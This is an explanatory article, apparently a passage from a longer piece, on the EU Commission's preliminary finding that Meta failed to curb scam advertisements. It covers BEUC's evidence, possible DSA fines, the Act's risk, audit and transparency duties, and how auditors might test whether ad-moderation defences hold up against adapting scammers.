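Consumer groups have tested Meta's reporting tools. *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns*, from the European consumer organisation BEUC, draws on evidence from 13 of its member groups. BEUC says Meta "rejected" nearly 43% of the advertisements flagged as illegal, apparently meaning that it turned down the reports. BEUC does not state how many advertisements the groups reported or whether Meta removed the other 57%, and the groups judged for themselves what was illegal. Still, missed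 detection can't explain the figure, because these advertisements had already been reported to Meta.

The findings are preliminary. Meta can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*. Three days before the announcement, Meta avoided a fine in another part of the same investigation by agreeing to make illegal content easier to report.

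If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, depending on the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach. Meta's revenue in 2025 was more than $200 billion, so the maximum fine would be over $12 billion. The Commission's earlier fines under the DSA have been much smaller, including €120 million for X and €200 million for the shopping platform Temu, according to PPC Land. Meta's staff estimated that higher-risk scam advertisements bring in $7 billion a year worldwide. A €200 million fine would equal about 11 days of that revenue, while the maximum fine would exceed a full year of it. For a company that weighs fines against revenue, the expected size of a fine matters as much as its likelihood.

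### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The table lists the four that most directly affect automated defences.

| Duty | What the platform must do | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (Article 34) | Assess serious risks every year, including the effects of its advertising and moderation systems | How to measure the risks |
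| Risk reduction (Article 35) | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which may include testing and adapting its algorithms | Which tests to run |
| Audit (Article 37) | Pay for an independent audit every year | Whether auditors try to evade the defences |
| Transparency (Articles 15 and 42) | Publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of its automated moderation | Which indicators to use |

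The last duty does not specify precision or recall, although its wording suggests them. A company could instead report the share of its removals that users successfully appealed, which would leave out wrongful removals that nobody appealed and scams the system missed. Platforms also have to break the indicators down by EU language. This could show that a classifier works well in English and poorly in Estonian, but not whether scammers had already found a way around the English classifier.

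Article 34 comes closest to addressing attackers who adapt. It requires platforms to examine how deliberate manipulation, including fake accounts and automated abuse, affects the risks on their service, and to repeat the assessment before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. However, a company could describe the main tactics and its response to each without measuring how often attackers succeed after seeing that response.

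Auditors could go further, because rules that the Commission adopted in 2023 let them experiment on a platform's algorithms. They could submit harmless imitations of scam advertisements from new accounts, change the ones that Meta rejects and try again, recording how many attempts and how much time and money it takes to get one approved. They would also have to submit ordinary advertisements from new shops to count false positives. The law does not explicitly require such a test.

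The DSA also makes the tactic described in Japan easier to detect in Europe. Under Article 39, large platforms must keep a searchable record of each advertisement until a year after they last showed it. If they remove one for breaking the law or their own rules, its content and the advertiser's name disappear from the record, but the reasons for removal must stay. Investigators could therefore notice a burst of removals just before or after an inspection.

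The Commission's case against Meta goes beyond the DSA's reporting duties, because the Commission objects that Meta's measures did not change even though the scammers' tactics were well known. If the final decision upholds that objection, large platforms will have a legal reason to show that their defences still work after attackers adapt. They will also have a reason to dispute what counts as a fair test, since the DSA does not define one.
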